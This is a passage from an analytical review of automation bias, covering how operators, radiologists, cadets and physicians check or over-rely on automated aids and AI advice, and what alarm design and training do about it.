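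Several other students had opened every reading they needed without taking in what it showed, so the display should make it easy to see when the readings contradict the recommendation, not just show the numbers. For example, an aid that diagnosed a fault in the life-support system could show the nitrogen flow that this fault would produce next to the actual flow. The student would then only have to notice that the two numbers differed, not remember what each fault does.

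Showing operators the evidence behind a recommendation helps them catch errors only if that evidence comes from a source that does not fail along with the aid. On the 737 MAX, a display of the one sensor that MCAS relied on would have shown a pilot the same false reading the software was using. The pilot would have needed to see the second sensor as well. More evidence also takes up space and attention. Romeo and Conti warn that extra detail can overwhelm people in demanding tasks, so designers should choose the few readings most likely to expose an error.

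### Alarm thresholds

The designer of an alarm must also decide how likely a danger must be before the alarm sounds. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the loss from missing it and *F* the loss from a false alarm. The alarm should sound when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Alarms that sound when the probability is right at this threshold will be false about 98% of the time, even though the threshold is set correctly.

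The calculation assumes that people respond to every alarm. The deterioration alert in the previous section caught nine in ten patients at its sensitive setting and seven in ten at its strict one. Suppose nurses act on 95% of alerts at the strict setting, but only 70% at the sensitive one because so many are false. Then 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%, of the patients who need help get it at the strict setting, compared with 0.90 × 0.70, or 63%, at the sensitive one. The sensitive setting gets help to more patients only if nurses' response rate stays above 7/9, or 78%, of their rate at the strict setting.

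A strict setting has its own danger, because people are poor at catching what an aid has missed. In visual search experiments by Matzen and colleagues, summarised by Romeo and Conti, people found it harder to detect the AI's misses than its false alarms. This is probably because a false alarm gives them a particular place to check. A single false alarm may therefore be fairly easy to catch, but people learn to ignore the alarm after a long run of them.

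Experience may not protect against misses either. In the mammogram study, inexperienced radiologists were more likely than experienced ones to accept a rating that was too high, but all groups made similar numbers of omission errors. A hospital should not assume that its senior staff will notice the patients a strict alert leaves out.

A designer can set two alert thresholds, so that a likely danger sets off a sound and a less likely one puts a quiet mark on the chart. Nurses then get fewer interruptions and still have some sign of the doubtful cases. But they may come to treat the quiet mark as an all-clear, so the designer would need to test whether they still look at marked charts after weeks of finding nothing wrong.

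### Making checks cheap or unavoidable

Romeo and Conti see an apparent contradiction between the experiments on meals and mazes, since extra effort helped in the first and less effort helped in the second. The results are consistent if people compare the effort of checking an answer with the effort of accepting it. A good explanation makes checking easier. A forcing function prevents people from accepting the answer immediately, so they have less to gain by not thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing functions in much the same way. Features that do neither, such as a persuasive paragraph or an untested confidence score, give operators another reason to agree without making errors easier to find.

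Making checks easier is generally better than making them compulsory. In the earlier example of a very reliable machine, a check prevented 0.4 units of harm on average but took 1 unit of effort. A display that reduced the effort to 0.3 units would make checking worthwhile. Forcing the operator to check without reducing the effort would waste an average of 0.6 units per check, and she would probably look for a way around the requirement.

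Forcing operators to check a recommendation makes more sense when they bear little of the harm from errors. With the less reliable machine, a check took the operator 1 unit of effort and prevented 4 units of harm, only 0.4 of which would have fallen on her. Making the check compulsory would spare patients or passengers 3.6 units per case and leave her 0.6 worse off, a net gain of 3. That gain depends on her examining the evidence, because a box she can tick without looking catches no errors.

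## What kind of training makes operators check automation?

A display can show an operator the evidence, but she still has to look at it and take it in. Telling her that the automation can fail and that she must check it may not be enough. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

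Yet by then Manzey's own laboratory in Berlin had found that people checked automation more after failure-exposure training, in which the automation fails during practice and the trainee has to deal with it. The laboratory compared this training with a plain warning in a series of experiments between 2006 and 2010.

### Missed alarms in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with the simulated life-support system described earlier. In this version, the aid raises an alarm when something fails, identifies the fault and lists the steps to take, which the student carries out by hand.

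The aid can fail to raise an alarm, and then the student can discover the fault only by checking the tank levels, flow rates and graphs herself. It can also name the wrong fault, but then those readings won't match its diagnosis. Each reading stays hidden until the student clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers could record what each student looked at and when.

Twenty-four engineering students took part, but the researchers excluded one who had not followed the instructions, leaving 23 to analyse. The students first learned to manage faults without the aid in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for half the students, while for the other half it raised no alarm for two of the ten. The students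 exposed to these misses had to write down every fault they noticed, and an experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, misdiagnosed the last and was right about the rest. A fault the aid missed counted as unnoticed if the student had not acknowledged it before a reading left its target range.

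| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who did not notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Students who did not notice the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The figures for the first missed alarm appear to represent eight of ten warned students and two of eleven exposed ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be from about 20 to 80 percentage points.

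By the second missed alarm, the gap had almost gone because the warned students had caught up, while the exposed students had not got worse. The first missed alarm had probably taught the warned students what the others had learned in practice. In a chemical plant, the first missed alarm might cause an accident, so operators need to learn this beforehand.

It is less clear how the training worked. Exposed students opened about a third more readings while the aid reported no fault, which suggests that they caught the missed alarm because they were checking more. But students who noticed the first missed alarm had not checked significantly more than those who overlooked it. The sample may have been too small to show a link, or the exposed students may have learned to recognize a fault without an alarm. They had also received feedback on every practice unit, so the experiment cannot separate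 the effect of the failures from that of the feedback. An employer who copies this training should therefore include both the failures and the feedback.

The training had no visible effect on how students handled wrong diagnoses. Students in both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of all students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, in almost equal shares across the two groups. This is weak evidence that missed alarms don't affect how people treat diagnoses, because the study could easily have failed to detect a difference of 30 percentage points in either direction.

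Checking did matter for catching the wrong diagnosis. Over the first nine faults, students who went on to catch it had opened 89% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 49% among those who followed it. Even so, about a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

### Wrong diagnoses in training

Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had already tried the reverse in 2006, exposing students to wrong diagnoses in training. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary, these students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but did not look at the readings any more often while the aid reported no fault. The second result came from an exploratory analysis and would be weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with people learning to check only the function they have seen fail.

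Bahner and colleagues consider it a good thing that the students doubted the alarm but went on trusting the diagnoses, which had always been right during practice. In Lee and See's terms, the students' trust was specific. Bahner and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study by Muir and Moray found the opposite, with distrust spreading from one function of a system to another. Because distrust may not spread, a trainer has to show trainees a failure of each function that matters.

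*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported the experiment with 88 students in which experiencing a wrong diagnosis from the aid made students less likely to follow the next one. The researchers had again warned everyone to check the aid, and had admitted only students who passed a 45-minute test of managing faults unaided. Two of the 44 students with that experience followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 without it. With one more error among the exposed students, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

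Half of these students worked with the aid for two hours, long enough for the researchers to see whether the effect of one failure wore off. Students who met a wrong diagnosis at the start immediately lost much of their trust in the aid and regained it after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not fall as their trust returned. Over the two hours they opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had met no failure.

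This is probably what a trainer should want, since an operator can trust a reliable aid and still check it. It also makes a trust questionnaire a poor test of whether training has worked. On this evidence, a trainer who gave one at the end of the session might conclude that the lesson had worn off, even though the trainees were still checking almost everything.

Reichenbach and colleagues explain their results with two feedback loops. In one, correct advice gradually raises trust and makes checking seem less necessary. In the other, a failure has the opposite effect, which is much stronger. The trust ratings fit this account well, but the evidence on checking is weaker. Neither group's checking declined significantly over the two hours, and students were not significantly more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct advice. If correct advice does slowly reduce checking,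 two hours may be too short to see it.

A difference of about five points in checking also seems small next to a fourfold difference in errors. An average of 92% could include a few students who skipped many readings, and they might be the ones who made the errors. Exposed students may also have read the same numbers more attentively. This second explanation has some support from the students who opened every necessary reading, followed the wrong diagnosis and could not say afterwards what they had seen.

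How often people follow a wrong diagnosis varies much more between experiments. Manzey and colleagues report that between 21% and 75% of students followed one in two earlier Berlin studies that used much the same task. A hospital therefore can't predict its own error rate from these studies, but the comparisons between trained and untrained students within each experiment are more useful.

### Explaining the errors

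Simulators are expensive, so a briefing that worked as well would be useful. Skitka tested three briefings in a second experiment with the simulated flight task. The aid again failed to report six events and gave wrong instructions for six others.

| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against your instruments | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid against your instruments | 3.31 |
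| You must check, and these are the two errors people make with such aids | 2.59 |

Students who received the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, about a third fewer than students who were told only that they could check. The explanation covered both commission and omission errors, but it did not reduce omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reach the same conclusion in a journal article that appears to describe the same experiment.

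Skitka reports that the students who heard the explanation did significantly better than both other groups. But if the three groups were the same size, the published averages and spreads clearly support only the difference between 3.84 and 2.59. The difference between 3.31 and 2.59 could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear how much the explanation added to a firm order to check.

Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, and this made no difference. Because the word appeared beside right and wrong instructions alike, students couldn't use it to decide which ones to check, and they had good reason to ignore it.

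An explanation can reduce commission errors without changing omission errors, probably because a student who has learned to compare each instruction with the gauges knows when to look at them. To catch an event that the aid has missed, she has to keep glancing at the gauges throughout the flight, with no reminder and while also tracking a target. Knowing that the aid can miss events does not give her a routine for doing this. Practice with missed alarms might, which would explain why the Berlin students improved where a briefing had made no difference.

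### Second crew members and accountability

Pilots, nurses and control-room staff seldom work alone, and a colleague might catch what one person misses. Half of the 96 crews in Skitka's experiment had two students. One flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

Crews missed an average of 1.85 (31%) of the six events that the aid did not announce. If each member of a pair missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. But pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either type of error.

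One explanation is that people make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task as people working alone. The arithmetic may also have kept the co-pilots from watching the gauges. And because each pair shared one aid, nothing prompted either person to look when it was silent. Pairs might do better if one person worked with the aid and the other watched only the instruments, but this experiment did not test that.

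Skitka also found in her first experiment that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds. This suggests giving that responsibility back to them. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried something similar with professional pilots of computerised aircraft, but making the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance.

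Some pilots said they felt accountable anyway, both for their performance and for how they used the automation. These pilots were significantly more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But Mosier and colleagues found this in a post hoc analysis, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Making staff sign for each decision, or threatening to blame them, may therefore not produce the same behaviour.

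The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there, much as three of the Berlin students misremembered the nitrogen flow. Asking people afterwards whether they checked is therefore unreliable, even when they answer honestly, and records of what they opened are a better guide.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

The 2010 review is right that training doesn't prevent errors if "prevent" means eliminate, because some people in every trained group still made them. Two of the eleven students exposed to missed alarms overlooked the next one, and students who had been taught about commission errors kept making them. But the evidence is against the review's claim if it means that no training helps. The word "prevent" is misleading for an employer, who mostly wants to know whether training reduces errors by enough to justify its cost.

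The review's pessimism is more justified for warnings. Every student in the 2008 experiment had been warned, and about eight in ten of those who received only the warning overlooked the first missed alarm. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire alarm had also been told beforehand that they could check other instruments. The Berlin experiments show that adding exposure to a warning helps a good deal, but none of them included a group without a warning, so they don't show whether a warning is better than nothing.

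The Berlin results also fit the review's finding that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The students who were only warned practised with the aid for as long as the exposed students did, and the two groups' practice differed only in the failures and the feedback on them.

None of these experiments compared exposure with a good explanation. Both reduced commission errors, but on different tasks, so a hospital cannot tell from this evidence whether a lecture or a simulator session would reduce them more. The case for a simulator is stronger for omission errors, because exposure to missed alarms reduced them and the explanation did not.

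### Designing a course

If the hospital's deterioration alert also suggested a cause, it could fail to flag a patient, show a low risk based on old readings, or suggest the wrong cause. If nurses learn to check only the functions they have seen fail, a course that includes just one of these failures won't prepare them for the others. Each nurse should experience all three in simulation and learn afterwards which ones she missed.

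When an alert suggests the wrong cause, opening the patient's chart is not enough to catch the error. The trainer also has to teach the nurse to compare the chart with what she would expect to see if the alert were right. One way would be to ask her, before she opens the chart, what blood pressure and temperature the suggested cause would produce. The trainer could then pause the simulation and ask what she saw. Reichenbach and colleagues paused their simulation this way to measure what students had noticed. Nobody has shown that pausing to ask works as training, but it would at least reveal which nurses open the chart but miss what it shows.

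The trainer also has to decide when to introduce the failures. Barnett, in *Training People to Use Automation*, proposes four phases, based on research at the US Army Research Institute and elsewhere. Instructors first show new users what the automation does well, on jobs that are difficult or slow without it, and don't show any failures. They then teach more of its functions. They introduce its common failures, preferably in hands-on practice, only after users have come to depend on it. Later refresher courses concentrate on skills that people seldom use or easily forget.

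This order is meant to prevent disuse, because people who would rather not use a system may take an early failure as proof that they were right. Barnett gives the example of an army commander who had received little training on an automated command system and relied on paper maps instead. He started using the system only when his unit moved off the edge of his maps.

Barnett did not test this advice in an experiment, and the Berlin results support it only in part. A wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session sharply reduced trust, but trust recovered and the better checking remained, so the early failure did no obvious lasting harm. But these students were in a paid experiment with the aid in front of them. A nurse who distrusts an alert on a busy ward can ignore it for months and miss the 20 correct warnings that might restore her trust. Barnett's order also carries a risk, because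 staff who start using the alert at work before the third phase will first see it fail on a real patient.

Training can also make people check too much. Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues report how often exposed students rejected correct diagnoses. Such rejections could cancel the benefit of the training, as they did for operator B in the earlier example. Bahner and colleagues also do not report whether the extra checking slowed the students' other tasks, and on a ward it would take time from other patients.

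Exposure might also give trainees a false idea of how often the aid fails. The Berlin aid missed two of the ten practice faults, but an aid in service might miss one in a thousand. An instructor can tell trainees the real rate and explain that the course fits years of failures into an afternoon. It would be worth testing whether trainees still check as carefully once they know this.

### How long does the effect last?

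The longest follow-up in these experiments was about two hours. Bahner's students took a 100-minute test straight after practice, and Reichenbach's worked for at most four half-hour blocks after the first failure. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that in real work such effects develop over months and years. An operator may work hundreds of shifts between one failure and the next, and these experiments don't show whether she would still be checking after the first fifty.

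The figures from Reichenbach and colleagues show a very faint sign that the effect of exposure to a wrong diagnosis fades. Among students who had already encountered one, none of the 22 tested after five further correct diagnoses followed the next wrong one, compared with two of the 22 tested after 20. Such a small difference could easily be chance. If the effect does fade, employers would have to repeat the exposure and would need to know how often.

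It is also uncertain whether professionals would respond the same way, because all the participants in the training experiments by the Berlin group and by Skitka were students. Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students are fairly similar to the people who operate such systems, but the students' mistakes had no real consequences. An operator who could cause a toxic leak may check more carefully than a student from the start, leaving less for training to improve. She may also have years of experience with an alarm that has never failed, so two failures in a simulator might not change her habits. The 2010 review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, so employers have no reason to assume their staff are immune.

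An employer whose operators regularly return to a simulator could test whether experiencing a missed alarm in training makes them more likely to notice one later. It could expose half of them, chosen at random, to a missed alarm in one session. Six months later, it could insert a single missed alarm into everyone's session and count how many people in each group noticed. If the training reduced the share who failed to notice from 40% to 20%, the employer would need about 80 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Operators tend to expect trouble in a simulator, so the six-month test should take place during a session that is officially about something else.

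## Does training improve how people use AI advice?

The Berlin students practised with a simple aid that could fail in only a few ways. Professionals who use AI decision support usually have other kinds of preparation, and people call all of them training. A radiologist has domain expertise from years of reading scans. She may have general AI education from a course on how AI works and where it goes wrong. She may also have tool practice from an hour spent trying out the tool her hospital bought.

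When the tool is wrong, expertise can help her judge the scan for herself, AI education can remind her that such systems make mistakes, and practice with the tool can show her which mistakes it makes. To find out whether any of these works, researchers have to look at what people do when the advice is right and when it is wrong. Measuring attitudes is a poor substitute, because people can distrust an aid and still follow it, as the students in Skitka's study did.

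### Expertise in the job

The mammography experiment mentioned earlier compared radiologists at three levels of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A simulated AI system that appeared real suggested a rating for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

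| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group scored less than three points higher than the least experienced when the AI's suggestion was right, but about 26 points higher when it was wrong. The value of experience therefore depends on how often the AI errs. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the set of 40, the most experienced group would by these figures get about 71% of images right and the least experienced about 62%, compared with 70% for the AI alone. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, the gap between the groups would shrink to just under four points. A hospital with an accurate AI might therefore see little difference between its junior and senior staff, even though the juniors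 would still follow most of the AI's errors.

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have read the same images without one. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder, accuracy on them would have been somewhat lower anyway.

A smaller study avoids this problem. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without AI. The AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on some of the scans. Without AI, all three experience groups rated between 60% and 63% of those scans as unremarkable. With AI, the figure fell to 23% among inexperienced readers and 47% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The very experienced readers seem to have been harder to mislead, though no better at reading these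 scans alone. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, apparently by three people, so one or two unusually stubborn experts could account for the result.

The experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment had no such advantage with omission errors. In another mammography study, reported in the trade publication AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI did not flag the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these cases less, and knowing what a tumour looks like does not help a radiologist who barely looks at the place where it is.

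The experiments with wrong suggestions show what happens when the AI fails, but they don't show that radiologists do worse with a real AI than without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical studies, describes a Swedish trial that measured the combined effect of the AI's successes and failures. The trial assigned about 106,000 women at random to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it.

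Researchers cannot randomly assign people 20 years of experience, and those who stay in a speciality that long may differ from those who leave. Even if experience does cause the resistance, a hospital cannot provide it in a course, and regular use of AI may erode it, as the next section discusses.

### General knowledge of AI

An employer can teach everyone the basics of AI in a few days, so it would be useful if this were enough to improve how people use its advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries that looked for a link between people's background in AI and how they used AI advice. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and then said whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They usually then received advice from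 either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions (knowledge), use of AI and programming (experience), and how much they had heard about AI (familiarity). They expected a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They predicted that complete beginners would avoid AI advice, people with a little background would rely on it too much, and those with the most would use it about the right amount.

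| Background in AI | Predicted switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Switching after AI advice rose and fell as predicted. This suggests that a short introductory course might turn sceptical beginners into overconfident ones, which would be a worry for employers.

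But the experiment does not establish this, because it measured how often people switched rather than how often they were wrong. The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right or wrong, so people at the top of the scale, who switched 16% of the time, were not necessarily using the advice well. Calling the middle group biased and the top group well calibrated assumes what the experiment needed to show.

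Many participants also seem to have been guessing. In the five practice rounds, which had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, compared with the 2.5 expected from random guessing. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to switch to the answer of an "extensively tested" system, but her switch is weak evidence that she would also give up a judgement she had good reasons for.

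There is also little evidence about people at the top of the scale, because only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. People with a strong background in AI may also differ from others in age, occupation or interest in the task. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for several such differences, but they did not teach anyone about AI, so they could not measure the effect of teaching.

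### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from the same aircraft task. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point took part. All cadets there learn about AI and how to work with it, as well as about warfare and military decisions. The researchers compared the participants with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

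The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers and does not explain the difference. The summary tables give 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets, while the text gives 11.6% and 6.5%. The lower figures might count only switches to wrong answers, since about half the advice was wrong. Counting only the easy rounds probably would not explain the gap, because difficulty changed switching by only about three percentage points in the nine-country experiment. The choice of figures hardly affects the comparison between the groups, because cadets changed their answers 61% as often as the public by the first set and 56% as often by the second.

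Switching less is not necessarily better, so the accuracy results matter more. Kahn and her co-authors based these results only on easy rounds with AI advice, where a participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

| Easy rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
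| The same, as a share of answers where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they are percentages of all answers, including those for which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, it misled the public about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

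The last row appears to show that cadets rejected right advice as often as the public did, but these rejections probably include cases where people agreed with the advice. The paper likely counts people as following advice only if they switched to it, so someone who had already given the right answer would count as rejecting right advice. The rejection rates would otherwise be hard to believe. If about half the advice was right, the public received right advice about 800 times, and 718 rejections would mean they rejected it about 90% of the time. The same calculation gives about 89% for the cadets.

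If so, we can learn little about disuse from the experiment. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias but just as prone to algorithm aversion. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second probably reflects how often people's first answers were right. A better measure would count only cases where a person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

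### Did West Point's training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education made them better at using AI, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and those who apply may be unusually careful or interested in military aircraft. The cadets were also mostly men (72%, compared with 43% of the public sample) and all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and the 44.6% of invited cadets who completed the survey may have been keener than the rest.

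The researchers also surveyed the two groups at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later. They argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's knowledge of AI had probably not changed much either. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater AI background reflects the spread of AI tools since 2022. By 2025, a cadet could have learned from using a chatbot, rather than from West Point, that AI makes mistakes.

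Perhaps the most important difference is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. Someone who can see that an aircraft has enemy wings has a reason to reject an AI that calls it friendly. The cadets' advantage may therefore come from skill at this small task that they gained by reading the instructions.

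The gap is still large after adjusting for practice scores to account for skill, but skill could still explain some of it. The practice score comes from only five rounds, and someone who guesses every time will get at least four of them right about 19% of the time. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the effect of skill.

The same analysis gives another reason to doubt that AI education was responsible. Among people from the same group, a stronger AI background did not significantly reduce the chance of following wrong advice. If knowing about AI had protected the cadets, it should also have protected members of the public who knew more about it. But the background score may be too crude to detect the effect, and West Point may teach something the score does not capture, such as a habit of checking.

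The cadets' attitudes to AI would not have predicted the difference in behaviour. They scored slightly higher than the public on the overall measure of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), although they were less likely to think that AI is more accurate than people. Attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

The cadets did respond to how the adviser was described. According to the figures in the text, they changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while the public treated the two almost alike. Paying attention to the description did not help in this experiment, because it had no bearing on whether the advice was right, but it probably would help with a real tool that was described honestly.

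West Point could test its training by randomly assigning cadets to take their AI classes in the autumn or the spring, then running the experiment in between. The two groups would have come through the same admissions process, with the same year's experience of chatbots and roughly the same skill at identifying aircraft. Any difference larger than chance would explain would then be due to the classes.

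### Physicians trained to use language models

Some doctors now consult large language models such as ChatGPT, which generate text in reply to a question. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether doctors with AI training could resist such a model's errors. *Trust or Verify?* (2025) describes their plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

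The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to phrase questions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical sources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, were offered the model's unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

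Three physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing which advice each doctor had received. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

Each error probably had a larger effect than these averages suggest. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, an average loss of 14 points over six cases means a loss of about 28 points on those three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have seen the wrong advice.

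Twenty hours of AI education did not fully protect these doctors. But every doctor had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points, or 25. Sánchez likewise treats findings from trials that lack the necessary comparison group as signals to investigate, not as demonstrated effects.

To measure the effect of the course, researchers would have to randomise both the course and the errors, giving four groups. If the course reduced the loss from 14 points to 7, and scores varied as much as they did in Pakistan, the trial would need about 240 doctors to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. That is over five times as many as took part, but most hospitals that plan to train their whole staff could contribute by training half of them first.

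Training might also help doctors accept good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that doctors with access scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. For the doctors with access, failing to use the model's right answers appears to have been a bigger problem than following its wrong ones.

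*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that language models may help doctors more when combined with AI education. This is plausible but hard to establish, as one relevant trial shows. In *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, registered by Akhtar (2025), all the doctors completed at least ten hours of training before the researchers randomised access to ChatGPT-4o. The trial can therefore measure how much the model helps trained doctors. Measuring the effect of the training would require comparing them with untrained doctors in another trial, who worked in a different country with different cases and a different model.

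### Practice with a particular tool

Doctors can learn from general education that AI makes mistakes, but not which particular recommendations to doubt. Practice with the tool itself can be more specific, depending on the cases it includes. The radiologists in the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which, if anything, would have taught them to rely on the AI. Because they all had the same introduction, the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed to their later errors. The Berlin experiments on failure exposure give a reason to include some wrong suggestions in practice.

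In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests that teaching users how a system reaches its conclusions could reduce automation bias. This may work for a system that follows written rules. But Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, points out that even the developers of machine-learning systems often do not know which features of a situation the system uses. A trainer can more easily show staff the tool's record of right and wrong answers on different kinds of cases.

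Suppose an AI reads 95% of ordinary scans correctly but only 60% of scans with dense tissue, which make up 10% of the total. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. A radiologist working alone is right about 80% of the time on both kinds. If the hospital tells her only the AI's overall accuracy, she has good reason to follow it on every scan, and she too will be right 91.5% of the time. If she also learns that the AI is less accurate on dense scans and reads those herself, she will be right 93.5% of the time.

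A course like this should end with a test that includes right and wrong AI advice on both dense scans and other scans. A trainee who has learned the lesson will reject more of the AI's errors on dense scans without rejecting more of its right answers on other scans.

The same information can also appear on screen when users make a decision. Lahore University of Management Sciences registered a 2026 trial of this approach, titled *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The display combines a reminder of ChatGPT-5.1's usual accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. All 72 doctors in the trial report of the same name had already received AI training, so the trial tests the display on trained users and doesn't test the training itself.

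### Fluent errors

Practice with failures is harder to organise for a language model than for the simple Berlin aid, because a language model can invent a fact, leave out a diagnosis, misread a laboratory value or reason badly from correct information, and doctors word their questions differently. If doctors, like the Berlin students, learn to check only the function they have seen fail, a few examples of invented facts may not prepare them for a missing diagnosis.

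Doctors also can't easily tell from the difficulty of a question whether the AI's answer is likely to be wrong. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading general-purpose AI systems as "jagged", meaning that they succeed at some hard tasks and fail at some that look simpler. A doctor can reasonably expect a colleague who solves difficult cases to manage easy ones. If she expects the same of a language model, she may leave a wrong answer unchecked because the question looked easy.

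The wording of an answer gives little help either. A person's hesitation or clumsy phrasing can suggest that they are unsure, but language models produce clear, well-organised text whether or not the content is right. Endsley argues that the more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is for people to judge whether to trust it. She does not present this as an experimental finding. The trial in Pakistan is consistent with her argument but does not test it, because the researchers did not compare fluent errors with the same errors in awkward or hesitant language.

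If Endsley is right, a trainer should teach doctors not to use style as evidence and give them something else to look for. Trainees could write down their own diagnosis, the two or three most important facts in the model's answer, and where they could confirm each one. This takes time, and the earlier experiments on judging first suggest that many errors would still go uncaught, but it would at least direct doctors' attention to claims they can check.

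### Updates can make training out of date

Developers can also change an AI after its users have learned how it behaves. Endsley notes that users may not know about the change, and so may not update their understanding of what the system can do. The crew in the first 737 MAX crash had a similar gap in their knowledge.

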